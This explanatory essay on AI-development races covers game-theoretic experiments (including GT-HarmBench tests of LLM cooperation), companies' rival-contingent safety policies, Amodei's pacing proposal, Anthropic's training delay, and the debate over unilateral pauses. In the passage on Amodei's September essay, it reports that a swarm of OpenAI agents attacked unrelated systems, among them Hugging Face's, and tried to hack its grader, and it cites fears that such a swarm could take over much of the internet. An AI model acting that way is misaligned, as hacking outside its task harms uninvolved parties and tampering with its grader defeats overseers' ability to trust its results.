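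In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on a much wider range of situations. They based 1,535 short scenarios on a catalogue of AI risks and gave each the structure of one of six simple games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. Each model played against itself, without communication. The models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of all scenarios, but both sides cooperated in only 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Individual models ranged from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

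Comparing a model's results in different games gives a clue to why it defects. Failing to cooperate in a stag hunt suggests that the model doubts the other side will cooperate. GPT-5.2 cooperated with itself in only 31% of stag hunts but 59% of prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 85% of stag hunts but 18% of prisoner's dilemmas, which looks more like a response to temptation.

These tendencies depend on how the dilemma is presented. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the models defected about 91% of the time. Adding the payoffs to the stories also made several models less cooperative, though it had almost no effect on others.

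Telling the models what to expect from the other side sometimes backfired. In games of chicken where the two sides could exchange messages or make agreements, a model often drove straight on when told the other would give way, which is the best response. But both sides had received the same reassurance, so mutual crashes rose from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with agreements. A trusted mediator who privately advised each side worked much better, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the games.

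### Fear, retaliation and excuse

Fear can explain a defection only when the other player's move is uncertain. *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games* isolates this fear by comparing repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which players move at the same time with ones in which they take turns. Taking turns does not change whether cooperation can be an equilibrium, but the second player no longer has to guess. Once players had some experience, taking turns raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points where the incentives to cooperate were moderate, but made little difference where they were very weak or very strong. So much of the defection in the moderate cases came from uncertainty about what the other player would do, which is the strongest evidence here that "they might defect" is often a sincere reason.

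Retaliation is harder to identify. Someone who defects against a known defector in a single round has nothing left to fear, but also earns more by defecting, so the 97% who did this in Shafir and Tversky's experiment could have been angry or could have wanted the money. A game of chicken could separate the two motives, because a player who answers defection with defection there earns less than one who gives way. In the laboratory race, unsafe development earned more in every round, so copying a rival's unsafe choice is no better evidence of anger. The researchers asked participants for their reasons afterwards, but based their analysis on the choices.

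The experiments with mice are the most relevant to the excuse that refusing would change nothing, because the victim was neither a player nor a rival. People took the money more readily when they thought their refusal would make no difference, but the experiments can't show how many would have taken it anyway and merely felt better about it because of the excuse.

Low stakes limit all of these results. Participants played for a few pounds or euros, usually as strangers who would never meet again, and did not have to justify themselves to voters or shareholders. In the laboratory race, the worst outcome was earning nothing from the race, and one player's setback never harmed the other. A player who suffered a setback ended up only slightly worse off than one who lost, so C, which measured how much worse a disaster is than losing in the two-developer race described earlier, was close to zero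 here. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would copy a reckless rival if the disaster could kill them both, or people outside the race. A much larger C would give them a stronger reason to hold back, but also more to fear from a rival who did not.

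## AI companies and the claim that others will build it regardless

AI companies race for far higher stakes than players in laboratory games, and they have to explain themselves in public. Their leaders often say that holding back alone would achieve little because rivals would carry on. Some companies have made their safety rules depend on what rivals do.

### Anthropic's case for taking part

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Amodei as saying outright, in an earlier essay from January 2026, that others will build AI regardless.

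The argument about authoritarian powers works better for a country than for a company. If OpenAI and Google would carry on without Anthropic, its withdrawal would leave them, not China, in the lead. China would gain the lead only if the other American companies also stopped, which would contradict the premise that they would build it regardless. Anthropic can still say that it lengthens the American lead, but that is a smaller claim, and its strength depends on how much Anthropic adds.

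Amodei gives a different reason for Anthropic's existence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says the company is supposed to show that responsible practices are possible and so push other companies to adopt them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He denies that the aim is to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

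This is a version of the claim that taking part does good, but it relies on influencing rivals rather than on keeping out a worse replacement. It therefore assumes that rivals respond to what Anthropic does, so someone who believes it needs a further reason to think rivals would ignore Anthropic if it slowed down. One possible reason is that rivals copy practices that are easy to adopt and help them recruit, but not restraint that would make them lose their place in the race. That seems plausible to me, but it would mean that the Race to the Top works least well where safety would set a company back the most.

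In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example prompts others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Amodei admits the tension, writing that a leading company has the most influence but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that a company in second place can still influence others for the better, though less strongly. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to compete for first.

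### Safety rules with a clause about rivals

In 2023 Anthropic promised to halt work that might be dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), it loosened that promise in early 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic explained that policy had shifted from safety towards competitiveness and growth.

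The new condition has some logic. A company that is far ahead can reduce the danger by pausing without losing its lead, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a company achieves nothing by slowing down when it is level with a rival that will always race. But the condition ignores the possibility that level rivals might both be willing to stop. Two equally advanced companies with this rule could each carry on because neither was far ahead, even if neither had done anything reckless. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

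The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy already let the company lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's stated reason was that it would then add little to the total risk. A developer with a fast rival in the two-player race could make the same argument.

OpenAI adopted a clause of this kind in April 2025. As Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the company may relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the competitor.

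The last condition stops two companies from undercutting each other without end, because neither may go below the other, but a careless third company could still lower the standard for both. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10 and one developer released a dangerous system at level 2, a company at level 8 could drop to just above 2 and still be the more protective of the two. Only the condition about overall risk would then limit the drop, and OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met.

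Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in February 2025, is looser still. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI can invoke its clause only after a rival has released something dangerous, while Google DeepMind can invoke its clause when other companies have merely failed to adopt similar safeguards. Anthropic can invoke its own when a competitor is too close.

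### The proposal to pace the frontier

Employees complained about the pressure on their companies before Amodei did. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

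Amodei went further on 12 September and gave two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared this could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, including those of the company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded it. He thought a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

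Amodei proposed three steps, which he called pacing and distinguished from a halt:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

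Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei said that parts of the second were legally difficult and would need government support, because competitors that agree to hold back a product may break competition law.

The heads of rival companies quickly expressed support. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also in favour.

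Altman's promise is some evidence for the Race to the Top, because he matched a rival's new commitment within days. But he matched the least demanding of the three steps. Musk's distinction also matters, because a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one. A rule about releases would therefore not restrain the part of the race that worried Amodei most.

### Objections from governments and critics

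President Trump rejected an AI slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposed slowdown an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and to protect an American monopoly.

Beijing had some reason to be suspicious. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its restrictions on exports of advanced chips. He can argue that a longer American lead gives everyone more time to be careful. To China, though, this looks like an invitation to slow down while remaining behind, which is worth less than a mutual halt between equals. If China refused that offer, it would not show that China would refuse every offer.

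Amodei wrote in November that the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and had called for measures similar to his evaluators. But according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, neither government had agreed to slow AI through regulation.

Other critics distrusted the company making the proposal. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it stoked fear to get rules that favoured it. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reported the charge but judged that Amodei and his colleagues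 were sincere.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, expressed the suspicion of a cartel most directly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would regulate it.

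Sincerity does not answer this charge, because a limit on AI progress could protect the leading company's position even if its founders truly fear a disaster. A rule that slows the most advanced company first would reduce its lead, while one that freezes every company where it is would preserve that lead. Amodei's plan could have either effect, because he left the limits for companies and governments to agree on.

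### Six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. No particular incident prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Amodei said he would extend it if progress on safety was not good enough by January.

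Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, though safety research was exempt. Amodei asked Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over another American company, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over China, the low end of the range he gives for American companies. On his own figures, then, the other American companies are the more pressing concern, and fear of China does not explain why the delay could not be longer.

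In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from release between February and June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Yet in September, Karpf still described Anthropic as winning. This is only one case, and it concerned a release rather than a training run, but it suggests that a company can survive a few months of restraint better than talk of a race implies.

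Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check the delay, since they never saw the original schedule and Anthropic decides when it is ready to resume. The article also gives evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October, where a false statement would have carried legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the essay, but this doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

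If one company delays its work by six weeks, the world may gain only a few days before a dangerous capability arrives, or none. Suppose Anthropic would be the first to reach the capability and a rival would reach it ten days later. If only Anthropic waits six weeks, the rival gets there first and the world gains ten days. The world gains nothing if the rival was going to be first anyway, and the full six weeks if both companies wait. The company that waits also keeps improving its existing models, which reduces the gain further.

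This supports the companies' complaint that restraint works much better when it is shared, but it doesn't make the delay pointless. Anthropic could use the six weeks to protect the new model from theft and train it more carefully, and both would matter even if a rival reached the same capability first.

### Stopping alone

Some people think that a company in Anthropic's position should have stopped altogether. In March 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander doubted that such people existed. His Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* imagines an opponent who hears every proposal for a mutual pause as a demand that America stop alone. Alexander pointed out that the activist group PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger had all asked for a mutual pause, and he promised to criticise anyone who really wanted a unilateral one.

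By early November Alexander had found enough of them to write "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As Mowshowitz quotes him, Alexander uses the term for the view that companies worried about alignment must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, that their worried employees must resign, and that a worried country must restrict AI whatever other countries do.

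Alexander still wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of the hope for a good outcome lies in a fallback, Plan C. Under this plan, the companies that care most about safety build a lead, then use it to make their most powerful AI safe before less careful companies catch up. Plan C won't be possible if the safety-focused companies have already closed and their safety researchers have resigned. He therefore wants to work for a global pause without those companies giving up their lead.

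Alexander's argument depends heavily on how well the fallback would work. He puts the overall chance of catastrophe at about 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would succeed at least 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he found it wild to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, which would certainly prevent disaster, and a 70% chance that things go well without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 73%. If a campaign for stopping alone reduced the 70% to 60%, it would have to raise the chance of a global pause to about 33% to keep the overall chance at 73%. Someone who sees only a 10% chance that things go well without a pause starts from an overall chance of 19%. They would find a campaign that halved that 10% worthwhile if it raised the chance of a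 pause to 15%. These two people could agree completely on how rivals would react and still disagree about whether to stop.

Mowshowitz concedes that the fallback matters because a global pause is unlikely, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that the fallback would suffer if everyone who cared about safety stopped. But each person decides only for themselves, and he expects that a few more resignations and public warnings would make a global pause more likely and, on balance, probably help the fallback too.

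Mowshowitz also thinks that people who are building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. He says he doesn't put duties before consequences, and he allows that the work might be justified if its benefits outweigh its harms. But when Alexander likens the work to merely using the companies' products, Mowshowitz dismisses the comparison as the excuse that someone else will do it. His reply answers the claim that one more participant does no harm, but not Alexander's main claim, that a careful company in the lead does good.

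### A pause with an end

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander chose too easy a target. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a leading company announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. The company would move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause did not lead others to pause, it would resume training.

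One company can also define a pause more easily than several can. It knows its own teams and training runs, so it can start with a definition that suits them and strengthen it later in talks with other companies.

The time limit changes the calculation because the company loses only part of its lead if nobody follows. Suppose the benefit is 10 if others do follow. If a temporary pause that nobody follows results in a loss of 1, it is worth trying when the chance that others follow is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If a permanent stop that nobody follows results in a loss of 10, the chance has to be above 50%. Alexander's objection that stopping would destroy the fallback is therefore much weaker against Irving's plan than against the view he set out to criticise.

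Irving also disputes the common assumption that a company would agree to a conditional pause more readily than to a unilateral one. A conditional promise seems to commit the company to less, but the company must later decide whether others have met the condition. The evidence will be ambiguous, and rivals will have reasons to influence it. Irving says companies tend not to act on such evidence.

Suppose a company thinks its rival is equally likely to have paused or to still be racing, and then sees no sign of a new training run for two months. It would always see no sign if the rival had paused. If it would also see none 60% of the time when the rival was racing, because the rival was between runs or hiding one, the chance that the rival has paused rises only from 50% to about 63%, and few boards would halt a project worth billions on that basis.

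By contrast, companies do sometimes act alone on evidence about their own models, though their pauses may not last long. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. She adds that outside testers then told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

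Under Irving's plan, the company must still judge from ambiguous evidence whether anybody has followed, but it does so after it has already stopped, when the time comes to resume. Uncertainty about rivals tends to keep a conditional pause from starting. Here it might prolong the pause instead, unless managers took every doubt as permission to resume. They could guard against this by stating in advance what they would count as a response.

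### Whether the good side should race

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the fallback itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it with the views of an American technology entrepreneur who openly wants to dominate. He finds Alexander's version far more thoughtful, but thinks the two are the same in practice. Alexander and the entrepreneur both argue that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that the good guys must therefore build it first.

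Buterin draws on Alexander's own earlier writing, which praised methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Logical debate does this, but violence works equally well for both. Racing ahead because one trusts oneself is more like violence in this respect, since a reckless company can do it just as easily. Buterin wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

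His objection would hold even if Anthropic were the safest developer, because it is about what happens when everyone follows the rule "race if you think you are safer". Both players in Tan's model could follow that rule.

Alexander could reply that a better rule is for developers to let the safest of them go first. The argument would then favour careful companies over reckless ones, as Buterin wants, if independent evaluators could identify the safest developer, but without that check it favours whichever company is most confident that it is the safest. OpenAI's charter contains a similar, old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead, though OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

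| Position | Rivals' response | Difference in safety between developers | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: build, but more slowly | They copy good practices, but authoritarian states would not stop | Large, because the risk depends on how a developer builds | Build carefully, and stop if safe building proves impossible |
| Alexander: seek a global pause and keep a lead | They may well race on if one company stops | Large enough for a careful company's lead to matter | No duty to stop whatever others do |
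| Mowshowitz: support resignations and warnings | Uncertain, but pressure makes a pause more likely | Real, but even the best practices fall far short | A strong presumption against building |
| Irving: pause first, resume if nobody follows | Some may follow, and a trial would find out | Not essential to the plan | None needed, since the case depends on results |
| Buterin: reject racing as the good side | They justify racing in the same way | Not something to judge in one's own favour | Act as one would want everyone to act |

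### What an offer to stop would reveal

A company that says it is racing only because its rivals are implies that it would stop if they did, and it could say so publicly. In March 2026, protesters outside AI companies' offices asked them to promise to stop AI research if every other company in the world agreed to stop too. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) that Hassabis had informally agreed in principle, and that Anthropic had shown interest but had made no explicit commitment in its new safety policy.

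When an interviewer asked Hassabis in January whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country would pause, he replied, "I think so." Shapira, in *Special Report*, questions whether he was speaking for his company, because one of Google DeepMind's policy leads later mocked online the idea of a coordinated slowdown. The remark was not a binding commitment, so it is only weak evidence of what Google DeepMind would do.

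A formal promise to slow down might not be much better if its condition could never be met, since a company determined to race could make it without ever having to stop. Anthropic had earlier offered to slow down if all its competitors did too, and Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept". In June, when Anthropic said that the world should have the option of slowing down, Marcus complained in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* that the company would always find a less cautious rival to point to.

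The offer reveals more if the company might have to honour it. Suppose half of all companies are reluctant racers, which would prefer a mutual stop, and half would race anyway. Suppose also that 90% of the reluctant racers would make the offer, and the rest would hold back for fear of competition law.

| Condition for stopping | Determined racers that make the offer | Chance that a company making it is reluctant | Chance that a company refusing is reluctant |
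|---|---|---|---|
| Every company in the world stops | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| A few named rivals stop, and inspectors confirm it | 20% | 82% | 11% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The first offer should barely change what outsiders believe. The second is a fair test because a company that only pretends to be reluctant would risk having to stop. A refusal would also be informative, though a company could have good reasons to refuse, such as legal advice or serious doubts about the inspections. It should then be willing to say what change in the law or the inspections would resolve its objections.

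A serious offer would have to name the companies and countries that would need to hold back, say who would check compliance, and define what counts as stopping. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, so a limit on progress is hard to state precisely. A ban on training runs above a certain size would be cruder but easier to verify.

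Checking for defection is harder with AI than it was with missiles. Anthropic wrote in June that training runs are easier to hide than silos, and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Evaluators inside each company would help, since they could see a run that outsiders could not, but they would be less useful against a company or government that didn't admit them.

In October, more than two dozen researchers suggested relying on hardware instead. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that they want chip makers to stop producing chips that can train frontier models and to make chips that can only run existing ones, during a pause of perhaps ten years. They think governments could enforce this because few companies control the main steps in making advanced chips. The plan would let a company rely less on its rivals' word, but only governments could put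 it into effect.

Even a perfectly verified offer of restraint would test only the specific restraint offered. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone stopped, so Amodei does not say that rivals are all that keeps Anthropic from stopping.

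Amodei says something close to that about speed. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, and he wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic could offer to wait 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed to do the same, and the evaluators it already lets in could confirm the wait. The offer might need the government's approval under competition law, but it would not need China's agreement, because two months is well within the American lead by his figures.
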